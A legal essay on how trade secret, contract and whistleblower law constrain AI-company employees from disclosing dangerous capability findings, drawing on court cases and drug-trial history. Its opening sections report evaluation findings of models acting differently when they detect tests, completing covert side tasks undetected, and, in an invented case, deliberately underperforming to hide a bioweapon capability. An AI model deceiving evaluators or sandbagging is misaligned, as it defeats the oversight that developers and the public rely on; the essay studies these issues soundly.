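# Trade secret and confidentiality law as barriers to disclosing dangerous AI capabilities

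## What a dangerous capability finding is and what keeps it inside the company

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for dangerous abilities, largely with their own staff. These employees are often the first to learn that a model could help someone build a weapon, or that it misled its testers. In the United States, whether they may tell anyone depends mostly on law made for other purposes: trade secret law, contract law, securities law and scattered whistleblower statutes. A few states have written rules aimed at AI developers, but only since 2025.

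A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models; statutes define the term by computing power, revenue or spending. A capability finding is a test result or observation showing that a model can do something dangerous, or that it deceived its developers or testers.

### How developers test, and who sees the results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with its model Claude Mythos 5.1, describes weapons testing in detail. Testers try to find out how much help the model gives, and to whom. Anthropic sets one threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It sets a higher threshold at a model that could stand in for the few specialists able to develop a new weapon. Testers often use a version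 of the model without safeguards, because refusals reveal little about what the model can do. Automated tests give the model tasks and score its answers. In red teaming, specialists try to plan an attack with the model and then rate its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Uplift trials compare what people achieve with the model and without it.

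The results need interpretation. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses the lower line, and treated this one as if it did. It judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, fell short of the higher line, but concluded that the version without safeguards could still significantly help well-resourced attackers. This uncertainty matters legally because whistleblower statutes commonly require a reasonable belief in what one reports, and competent testers can read the same result differently.

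Testing for deception is difficult because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers put models through invented situations, monitor their use inside the company, and examine their internal computations for signs that don't appear in the written output. They also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no instance of sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, though the company ranked the model among the best it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. In 43% of audit transcripts, its successor, Mythos 5.2, showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, cites this figure from Anthropic's system card. It argues that Anthropic barely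 estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount a reassuring audit.

Quite a few people inside a developer may know what the public does not. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report with redactions (passages removed before publication), it made the removed text available to an internal review team, its technical employees and METR. METR is a nonprofit outside evaluator, meaning an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices under contract. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a later report, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version.

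Access of this kind comes with conditions. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), so the company under review decided whether it could be published. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and, periodically, a risk report covering all its models. These documents can contain unflattering news. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters against bioweapon requests had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the release of alarming information that thezvi thought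 Anthropic "did not have to disclose", but allowed that the company might be leaving out the worst.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas across the industry and recommended whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Outsiders can learn even less about models that a developer keeps for its own use, since a system card comes only with a release. In November 2026, more than two dozen unnamed sources described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models that many employees thought unsafe to release, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

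### Three separate questions, and six possible recipients

Arguments about cases like these tend to run together three questions:

- Must the company disclose the finding?
- May an employee disclose it?
- Is an employee who discloses it safe from dismissal?

A company's duty to publish a dangerous capability finding, its power to stop an employee from reporting it, and the employee's protection from dismissal or a lawsuit are separate legal questions. A company with no duty to publish a test result may still have no legal means of stopping an employee from reporting it to the government. An employee who breaks no law or contract by speaking may still be fired. A statute may forbid the dismissal but allow the company to sue over documents the employee took.

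Each answer also depends on who receives the information. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, distinguish disclosure to the employer, to a government body, and to anyone else, including the press. A finer division is useful for AI companies.

A manager is the obvious person to tell, and doing so gives away no secret, but the employee can still be dismissed for it. Ali (2026) points out in *Filling in the Gap* that some state statutes require employees to report to a supervisor first and others to the government first, so an employee can lose protection through an honest mistake about the order. The board of directors is also inside the company, and it can overrule the executives who made the disputed decision.

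An attorney receives the information in confidence and can advise on where to take it next. Among disclosures outside the company, whistleblower statutes most often protect those made to a government agency, though the agency may lack the expertise to judge what it receives. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) therefore proposes that any agency taking such reports have technical staff available.

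An outside evaluator may already know a good deal under its contract with the developer, but it is neither a public authority nor part of the company, so an employee who gives it material beyond the contract's terms has disclosed to a third party. Going to the press is the riskiest choice. Ganz and Koch argue for strong protection in almost every other case, but they advise against asking legislators to protect public disclosure because they consider such protection unprecedented in the United States.

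### The legal instruments

Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret risks a lawsuit and even prosecution, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Training methods fit the definition easily, but capability findings are harder to classify. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a developer's safety procedures could be trade secrets while their results, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be. A developer could answer that the result would reveal to competitors what its unreleased model can do. Some secrecy also serves the public, since LawAI warns that details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), federal law grants immunity from trade secret liability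 for certain confidential disclosures to officials or attorneys.

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a person promises not to share specified information. The parties decide what it covers, so it can protect much more than trade secrets. Developers may add a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI observes that an NDA deters people even when it might fail in court. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee from an anonymous survey who knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements they had signed.

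Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would consider important. A developer that misstates the results of its safety tests might therefore commit securities fraud, and an employee who reports the misstatement may have federal protection. This route is weak for AI safety because it depends on what the company has told investors. Wilson and colleagues note that a developer that made no public safety commitments could build a very dangerous model and leave its employees with nothing to report as securities fraud.

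Anti-retaliation statutes forbid employers from dismissing or punishing workers for protected disclosures. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on its content, its recipient and the reporter's belief. The content requirement excludes many safety concerns because, as Ali explains, most states require the employee to report conduct that is illegal or that the employee reasonably believes is illegal. New York is among the few states that also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. California's general statute requires a suspected violation, but the state's AI law, SB 53, partly fills this gap for frontier developers.

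### Employment at will

These statutes matter so much because they modify the rule of employment at will. Under this rule, which applies in every state except Montana, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason, and the worker may quit on the same terms, unless a contract or a specific law provides otherwise. Defenders of the rule value the flexibility it gives both sides. Ali answers that an equal freedom to quit means little to people who live from one pay cheque to the next.

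Ali gives the example of Catherine Coward, a nurse on a psychiatric ward in Georgia. After a patient attempted suicide, management asked staff what had gone wrong, and Coward told a supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible. The hospital fired her. Her claim under the state whistleblower statute failed because no Georgia law made understaffing illegal. An AI company employee who reports a dangerous but lawful model to a manager could be in a similar position.

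Judges in most states have created an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, but it is hard to rely on. Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia, reported that coworkers were sabotaging communication lines to earn overtime. Such sabotage was a crime, and Jarrell alleged that someone had died because the lines were down. In 2023 the state's highest court sided with the employer, reasoning that the criminal statute protected property and did not express a substantial public policy.

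AI workers have no federal whistleblower protection comparable to the provisions for workers in railways, aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining. Congress has protected whistleblowers one subject at a time, often through a clause in the statute that regulates an industry. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Act does cover private companies, but it addresses workplace dangers, and a model that might help a stranger build a weapon does not fit easily into that category.

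AI employees also have particular reasons to hesitate before reporting a danger. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data putting median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Existing whistleblower statutes do not explicitly mention equity. Foreign employees may lose their visas along with their jobs. In some states, an employer can argue that a safety tester who reported a danger made no protected disclosure, because finding dangers is a tester's ordinary work.

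### An invented finding

In this hypothetical case, an at-will employee of a frontier developer, who has signed an NDA, tests a new model before its release. One test shows that the model, with its safeguards removed, gives a novice serious help towards making a biological weapon. Another shows that the model hid this ability by recognising the developer's earlier tests and deliberately doing badly on them. The developer still plans to release the model.

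In version A, the developer publishes nothing false. It announces the model without mentioning either result and makes no claim about biological risk.

In version B, the developer states in its public report that the risk is low. That could be true even though the model is capable. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training towards known weapons, but still calls the remaining risk low, though not negligible, because of its safeguards. The developer in the invented case has no such explanation. Its report relies on the earlier scores, which the employee's second test has shown to be worthless, and omits both findings.

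## Trade secret law and its exception for whistleblowers, 1939 to 2016

Trade secret law can bind an employee even without an NDA, because the job itself may create a duty of confidence. If the developer in the invented case sued the tester, it would have to prove that the test results were trade secrets. The tester could dispute that claim or rely on an exception that Congress passed in 2016 for people who report suspected violations of law. Legislators and judges wrote these rules with formulas, customer lists and departing salespeople in mind, so applying them to a safety test is not straightforward.

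### How the definition widened

The Restatement of Torts, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute published in 1939, described a trade secret as a formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. The business had to use the information continuously, and a comment in the Restatement excluded facts about single events, such as the terms of a secret bid or the date for bringing out a new model. A single test result on an unreleased AI model looks much like such a fact.

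The Uniform Law Commission issued the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in 1979 as a model statute for the states. The Act dropped the requirement of continuous use and covered information whose value was only potential. Its official commentary included negative know-how, or knowledge of what does not work. For example, if long and expensive research proves that a process fails, a competitor would pay to know it. Almost every state has adopted a version of the Act. New York's courts still rely on the 1939 definition, so the same finding might be a trade secret under California law but not under New York law.

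Congress made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in 1996. In 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act also gave owners a civil claim in federal court, which companies often bring together with a state claim, according to Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten What a Decade of Litigation Tells Us*. The federal definition, quoted in the law firm client alert *How Safe Is That Harbor?* (Troutman Pepper, 2019), covers all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information that meet two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

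### Whether a capability finding qualifies

Secrecy is the easiest element for a developer to prove before release, when only its own staff and perhaps an outside evaluator have seen the result. A developer that describes a result in a system card gives up secrecy for what it publishes, but not for the transcripts and methods behind it. After release, outsiders can run their own tests, and a result that any competent user could reproduce in an afternoon is readily ascertainable. The weapons result in the invented case would stay secret longer, because the tester obtained it from a version without safeguards that the public will never get.

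Developers can also meet the requirement of reasonable secrecy measures without much difficulty. They restrict access to sensitive results and make employees sign confidentiality agreements. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that such agreements alone may be enough, at least when a court is only deciding whether a case can go ahead. Sharing a secret under a duty of confidence does not end its protection, so Anthropic could give METR the passages it had redacted.

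Most of the argument would be about independent economic value. A developer could say that a rival who learned of the weapons result would adjust its own plans and release dates. The deception result is a fair example of negative know-how. The developer paid to learn that a particular set of tests gives false reassurance, and this knowledge could save a rival months of building and trusting similar tests.

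However, a trade secret's value has to come from keeping the information away from people who could use it. A competitor that learned only that the model gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon would not learn how to train a better model, run the test or fix the problem. Publication would certainly hurt the developer, but the harm would come from alarmed customers, investors and officials, not from competitors using the information. A competitor could immediately use the model weights, the prompts that drew out the behaviour or the design of the test. LawAI warns that a whistleblower law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain each other's weights and algorithms by hiring the right employee.

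The distinction suggests that an employee who reports only the conclusion takes less legal risk than one who hands over the evidence. But an agency can do little with an unsupported conclusion, and the prompts and transcripts it would need are the material most likely to qualify as secrets. Outsiders also have difficulty challenging a company's claim of secrecy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; first published in the UCLA Law Review in 2019) points out that nobody can tell whether software qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, and that examining it may put the secret at risk. Companies therefore tend to just assert secrecy, and Katyal finds that courts often defer to them. No court appears to have decided whether an AI capability finding is a trade secret.

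### Safety data in the government's hands

The U.S. Supreme Court came close to the question in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress changed the pesticide statute so that the agency could use one company's data to judge a competitor's application, and could release much of the data to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without compensation. The U.S. Department of Justice replied in its brief that the label "trade secret" should make no difference, since Monsanto could still make and sell the pesticides. The Court sided with Monsanto on this point, holding that where state law treats safety data as a trade secret, the data is property protected by the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment.

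Monsanto's win was limited. According to Boyd in the Indiana Law Journal, the Court required compensation only where the government had explicitly assured the company of confidentiality before using its data. The statute gave that assurance for data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978. Monsanto had no such promise for earlier data, although O'Connor, dissenting in part, would have treated public disclosure of that data as a taking too. For data submitted after the 1978 change, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell.

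This somewhat helps a legislature that wants AI safety results, provided that it announces the terms in advance. But AI developers generally need no licence to release a model, so a court might not see the same exchange of data for permission. The developer xAI has already challenged a California disclosure law under the Takings Clause.

A footnote in *Monsanto* bears directly on capability findings. The Court explained that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an edge over competitors. If publication reveals a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company loses money because consumers value the product less, and the Court wrote that this loss cannot be the taking of a trade secret. The same reasoning fits an AI model that turns out to be dangerous. The footnote concerns what the government owes a company, so a court hearing a claim against an employee would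 not have to follow it. It is still the best authority available for treating a bare warning differently from the technical material behind it.

*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) deals with what the public can obtain from an agency's files. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores received through food stamps. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, lower courts had let agencies withhold commercial information only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, writing for three justices,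 would still have required some genuine harm.

Under the majority's rule, an agency could probably refuse to release a capability finding even if the finding gave competitors no advantage and so was not a trade secret. This makes it easier for an agency to promise confidentiality to a developer or an employee, but it also means that a report to the government may never reach anyone except the official who reads it.

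### Liability for telling

Civil liability for disclosing a trade secret does not require a profit motive. Under the federal definition that Troutman Pepper quotes, a person misappropriates a trade secret by disclosing it without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that they learned it under a duty to keep it secret. An employee who tells a journalist in order to serve the public could meet that definition. The court can forbid further disclosure and award damages, plus exemplary damages of up to twice that amount if the employee acted wilfully and maliciously. In extraordinary circumstances, it can order the seizure of property without warning the other side. The winning party may recover attorney's fees in some cases, including, according to Mondaq, a defendant who was sued in bad faith.

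The criminal offence is narrower. Under the U.S. Code's title on *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2023), a person who steals or discloses a trade secret faces up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the offence would injure the owner. An employee who warns an agency without seeking economic benefit for anyone does not fit this description well. A separate offence, economic espionage, carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine for people who intend or know that their act will benefit a foreign government. The benefit need not be economic, so this offence poses a greater risk to an employee who is considering taking a secret to foreign officials.

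### The immunity clause by clause

Federal trade secret law has contained an exception for whistleblowers since 1996. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the original version allowed people to report a suspected violation of law to a government body with lawful authority over that violation. It did not expressly allow them to consult a lawyer, and it did not cover a person who reported to the wrong agency. In the 2016 Act, Congress replaced it with an immunity proposed by Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, explains why they chose immunity in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017). Someone with a good defence may still have to pay for years of litigation to prove it, and that prospect would keep many people quiet, whereas immunity should end the case early.

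The rule, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), begins by shielding "an individual" from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law. The word "individual" leaves out organisations, so an evaluator's employee could qualify but the evaluator itself could not. Because the shield covers only trade secret law, a developer might still sue for breach of contract, for conversion (the wrongful taking of property), or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal statute against hacking.

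The employee may tell an attorney or, directly or through someone else, an official at any level of government in the United States. The official no longer needs authority over the suspected violation, which helps AI employees who may not know which agency is responsible. Katyal notes that the immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics, watchdog groups or the general public. It also does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators, and does not appear to cover those to foreign regulators, though the European Union has its own trade secrets directive with exceptions. Employees do not need immunity to report to a manager or the board.

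The employee must also make the disclosure "in confidence", a phrase Congress did not define. A private submission to an official clearly qualifies, and disclosure at a public hearing would not. In less clear cases, the employee would do well to request confidential treatment in writing, since a developer can later dispute whether the report was confidential.

The purpose requirement is the hardest for AI safety disclosures to meet. The employee must disclose the secret "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The suspicion can turn out to be wrong, and it can concern any law. Katyal considers this breadth the provision's main virtue and cites the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, as an example. In version B of the invented case, the developer conceals two results that contradict its public report.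 The tester could plausibly suspect deception and take the full results, including the prompts, to an official or a lawyer.

In version A the developer has made no false statement. However dangerous the model is, the employee has no violation to report unless some other law forbids the release or requires disclosure. The immunity does not cover an employee who sends the results to a federal agency purely as a warning, and LawAI reads the provision the same way. The employee would have to argue that the results were never trade secrets, or persuade a court to recognise an older and much less certain privilege. Employees therefore have less protection when a developer keeps silent about a danger than when it lies about it.

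The word "investigating" slightly widens the immunity for the employee in version A. People often consult lawyers to find out whether an employer has broken the law, and Katyal expects employees to use the immunity for this purpose. The employee can probably safely ask an attorney whether the release would violate any statute if they can name the kind of violation they suspect, but a general feeling that the release is wrong may not be enough.

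The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in a complaint or other court document, if the person files it under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. This part of the immunity does not require any particular purpose. Under a further clause, employees who sue over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their attorney and use it in the case, if they file any document containing it under seal and otherwise disclose it only by court order. The clause does not create a right to sue for retaliation, so an employee needs another statute for that.

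Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs confidential information. A reference to a separate policy on reporting violations is enough. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated after 11 May 2016. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees under the federal Act from a person who never received it. The penalty is mild, because the employer can still sue and win an injunction and ordinary damages. The clause does not cancel the confidentiality agreement or mention remedies under state law.

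### How courts have applied it

In the first reported decision, the court rejected the employee's defense. Timothy Loftus was a director at the insurance company Unum, whose lawyers interviewed him in September 2016 during an internal investigation of its claims practices. Security video then showed him leaving the building with boxes and a shopping bag of documents, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016). He returned a laptop but kept the papers, and Unum sued. Loftus replied that he had given the documents to his attorney to report and investigate unlawful conduct, and asked the federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade secret claims.

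In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the court refused to dismiss the case because it treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which a defendant normally has to support with evidence. At this early stage a judge must accept the facts in the plaintiff's complaint, and Unum's complaint did not establish which documents Loftus had taken, whether his attorney had all of them, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. The court also ordered Loftus and his attorney to return the documents and destroy every copy, based on the claim for conversion, to which the immunity does not apply.

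Menell argues that the court defeated the purpose of the provision, because any employer could now force a whistleblower into litigation by questioning the whistleblower's motives. The court counted it against Loftus that he had not filed a lawsuit, yet whistleblower cases usually begin with a private conversation with a lawyer, and the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, requires whistleblowers to file in secret. Menell would make the employer produce concrete evidence of an improper disclosure once the employee has sworn that there was none. This reading serves the aim of immunity better than the court's did, but it conflicts with ordinary procedure, because judges commonly treat immunities as affirmative defences. Even the later decision most favourable to whistleblowers did so.

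Wendy Christian successfully invoked the whistleblower immunity in Pennsylvania in 2018. She was suing her former employer, Lannett, for discrimination, and gave her lawyers more than 22,000 pages of company documents. Lannett countersued, and the court dismissed its federal trade secret claim. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) described this as apparently the first such dismissal. The circumstances were unusual, because the only disclosure that the 2016 Act could reach was made under the court's own order to exchange evidence. Seyfarth Shaw concluded that an employee can invoke the immunity more easily after filing a lawsuit, because the judge can then see which violation the employee is alleging. Troutman Pepper concluded from the case that companies should move quickly and sue first.

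Two other employees lost at the same early stage. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), a California court could not tell exactly what the employee had disclosed to a state agency or whether she had done so in confidence. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020), a Pennsylvania court could not tell whether an employee who had emailed company files to himself had passed them to a lawyer.

The fullest analysis so far is in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consultancy that tested internal controls at the energy company FirstEnergy, a role similar to that of a tester at an outside AI evaluator. After prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption case involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, Pircio downloaded 57 confidential files. The companies alleged that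 Clearsulting had already dismissed him. He gave the files to a lawyer, who gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both companies sued him.

The court dismissed the trade secret claims without waiting for evidence. The companies had attached to their complaint a letter from Pircio's lawyer, stating that Pircio had shared the documents only with counsel and, through counsel, with government officials. The letter followed the wording of the statute, and the companies alleged nothing to contradict it. They argued that Pircio might have had mixed motives, but the court answered that impure motives would not matter if he had disclosed the files no more widely than the statute allows. On this reading, "solely" mainly concerns what the employee did with the secret, which is much easier to prove than a state of mind. A resentful employee, or one who hopes to stop a product launch, could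 still qualify for the exception.

The companies also argued that Pircio had no right to open some of the files. The statute says it does not excuse otherwise unlawful acts, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". The court held that this clause preserves claims under other laws, such as the hacking statute, but does not narrow the immunity from trade secret claims. Otherwise a whistleblower could be immune for handing over a document but liable for obtaining it. Kirwan (2025), a retired California judge, takes a stricter view and writes that the 2016 Act will not protect people who wrongfully acquired the secrets. The Ohio decision does not bind other courts, and the allegations in it fell short of theft or hacking, so an employee who uses a colleague's password to reach a restricted evaluation may not get the same result.

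The hacking claim also failed, because Pircio had misused access he already had rather than broken in. Three months later, the Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow reading of the hacking statute in *Van Buren v. United States*. The contract claim failed to the extent that it rested on protected disclosures, because Pircio's employment agreement incorporated the immunity. The required notice therefore matters more than its penalty suggests, because a developer that copies the immunity into its NDA may lose the ability to enforce the NDA against a report the immunity protects. The companies could still pursue their remaining state claims in state court.

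### A public-policy exception and its critics

Before 2016, whistleblowers had to rely on a privilege that judges recognised case by case. The Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, which the American Law Institute published in 1995, makes the privilege depend on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person obtained the information. It lists disclosures of information about crimes or relevant to public health or safety as examples of what a court is likely to protect. This privilege is the only part of trade secret doctrine that could cover the employee in version A. The 2016 Act left state trade secret law in place, so the employee could still invoke the privilege against a state claim, but it is less clear whether it would succeed against a federal one.

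Few employees would want to risk their savings by relying on this privilege. Menell complains that its existence and scope were uncertain, and that some courts expected people without legal training to take only the relevant documents. One federal court warned in 2007 that whistleblower policy did not let disgruntled employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of proprietary documents. Other courts were more forgiving. Littler's *The Purloined Letter* (2018) discusses Charles Erhart, an internal auditor who removed audit reports, customer account details and correspondence with regulators from a bank. A federal court in California allowed him to argue that public policy excused this.

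Menell's answer was to let whistleblowers speak freely to a small group of people who must keep the secret. Attorneys have professional duties of confidentiality, and officials face legal penalties for leaking trade secrets. Katyal, who reports that Menell's research may have influenced the statute, applies the same idea to software, because employees can detect faults in a proprietary system that outsiders often cannot. Katyal cites figures showing that employee tips led to almost 40% of initial fraud detections, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The comparison with AI is reasonable as far as access to information goes. But fraud is illegal, and discriminatory software, Katyal's main concern, often is too, so neither example covers a danger that no law prohibits.

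Companies' lawyers have criticised the immunity as too generous to employees. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) warns that an employee could expose a company to penalties and reveal valuable secrets, and that the company "would have no recourse". This overstates the problem, because Unum got its documents back and the immunity does not cover an employee who also uses the secret to compete. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a Utah court protected disclosures to counsel and the Department of Justice but allowed claims that the defendants had used the same material to solicit patients and encourage malpractice suits. Troutman Pepper, which also writes for employers, calls the provision "quite narrow".

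A more serious objection is that companies may respond to the immunity by letting fewer people see sensitive information. Katyal quotes a lawyer who observed that people cannot disclose what they have no access to. At AI developers, narrower access would also make it harder for colleagues to catch mistakes in safety tests. Katyal argues that the immunity should go further, with a matching exception to the hacking statute.

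### Whether AI developers have used these laws against whistleblowers

CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026) counted a record 1,552 new federal trade secret cases in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, and reported a 92% jump in AI-related filings from the first half of that year. The prominent AI cases concern competitors. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files about its Grok chatbot before leaving for OpenAI. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI secrets while working with companies in China.

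No frontier developer appears to have sued an employee for disclosing a safety finding. A company has good reasons to avoid such a case, since it would have to describe the finding to a judge, at least under seal, and explain why information about a danger to the public was a valuable business asset. Employment contracts also often require private arbitration, so a claim could exist without any public record. The absence of known lawsuits gives employees only modest reassurance, because a letter threatening to sue may be enough to keep them quiet.

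## Drug companies and hidden trial results, 1962 to today

Drug companies once controlled their test results about as closely as AI developers do now, and Congress took much of that control away after a series of scandals. In one of the earliest, Beulah Jordan, a laboratory technician at Richardson-Merrell, quit after her superiors told her to falsify the records of monkeys that had received MER/29, a cholesterol drug. In early 1962 her husband mentioned this to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspector in his carpool. The agency found false data in the company's files. Richardson-Merrell withdrew the drug, which had given some patients cataracts, and later pleaded no contest to criminal charges.

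In October 1962, Congress amended the drug law, mainly because thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad. Since 1938, companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe. Now they also had to prove, with adequate and well-controlled studies, that it worked, and wait for FDA approval before selling it. Previously, an application took effect automatically unless the agency objected in time.

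### What the FDA receives and what it must keep secret

A company that wants a drug approved must give the FDA full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, including the unfavourable ones. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes the safeguards. The company registers with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. The protocol, or trial plan, must state in advance exactly how the company will collect and analyse the data. The company later submits the results with the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. The company therefore can't pick whichever measure makes the drug look best after seeing the results.

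During a trial, the company cannot wait until its application to report a serious and unexpected side effect that the drug may have caused. It must tell the FDA within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. After approval, it has 15 days to report any serious and unexpected event in a patient who took the drug, even if nobody has shown that the drug caused it. "Serious" covers outcomes such as death, hospitalisation and lasting disability, and "unexpected" means that the drug's label does not list the event.

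The FDA must keep much of this material confidential. The drug statute forbids FDA staff to reveal trade secrets that companies submit, and a broader criminal law punishes federal employees who leak confidential business information. For an unapproved drug, FDA regulations generally prevented the agency from confirming that it had received an application, unless the company had already said so. After approval, the FDA releases its reviewers' assessments with redactions, but usually not the company's full trial reports.

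Trial results are often confidential without being trade secrets. *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983) concerned a request for safety data on lenses that surgeons implant in the eye. The FDA had relied on the broad 1939 definition of a trade secret, but a federal appeals court held that, under the Freedom of Information Act, a trade secret must relate directly to how a company makes its product, and that health and safety results do not. The agency could still withhold results that qualified as confidential commercial information. The court was interpreting a law about government files, so its decision would not bind a court in a developer's lawsuit against an employee. Like the footnote in *Monsanto*, though, the decision distinguishes a product's dangers from the knowledge needed to make it.

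### Paroxetine and Vioxx

Drug companies had to show their studies to the FDA, but until 2007 no federal law required them to publish those studies where doctors and patients could read them (Begley, *Antidepressants beware the file drawer effect*). GlaxoSmithKline's antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, shows how this gap could affect patients. The FDA had approved it only for adults, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other patients, and Albert (2004) reported about 2.1 million prescriptions for children.

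In Study 329, the company tested paroxetine on adolescents. The drug did no better than a placebo on the main outcomes chosen in advance, but a 2001 journal article called it effective and generally well tolerated. Psychwatch's *Glaxo accused of Drug Fraud* (2004) relays press reports that a later trial, Study 377, also found the drug no more effective than a placebo. An internal company document recommended managing the release of the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact".

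In June 2004 the New York Attorney General, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for "repeated and persistent fraud", accusing it of misrepresenting and concealing what it knew about paroxetine in children. The lawsuit alleged that the company had suppressed four studies, according to CBS News' *NY State Sues Drug Giant*. California Healthline's *New York Attorney General Files Suit Against GlaxoSmithKline* called the case the first to contend that suppressing negative trial results was illegal. No law required publication, so Spitzer argued that the company had deceived doctors by showing them only the favourable evidence.

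In GlaxoSmithKline's defence, Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) points out that the company had given the FDA the results of all its paediatric trials and had presented the available negative and inconclusive ones at medical conferences. It settled within three months. According to The New York Sun's *GlaxoSmithKline Will Release Drug Studies*, it paid $2.5 million, a trivial sum for a drug with worldwide sales of almost $5 billion in 2003, and agreed to put summaries of its studies since December 2000 online. The publication requirement mattered more than the money. In 2015 independent researchers reanalysed Study 329 from the company's records and concluded that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe for adolescents.

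The case resembles version B of the invented finding, in which the developer makes a public claim and omits the results that contradict it. It also shows the limits of confidential reporting to a regulator, since doctors kept prescribing the drug to children while the FDA had the trial results.

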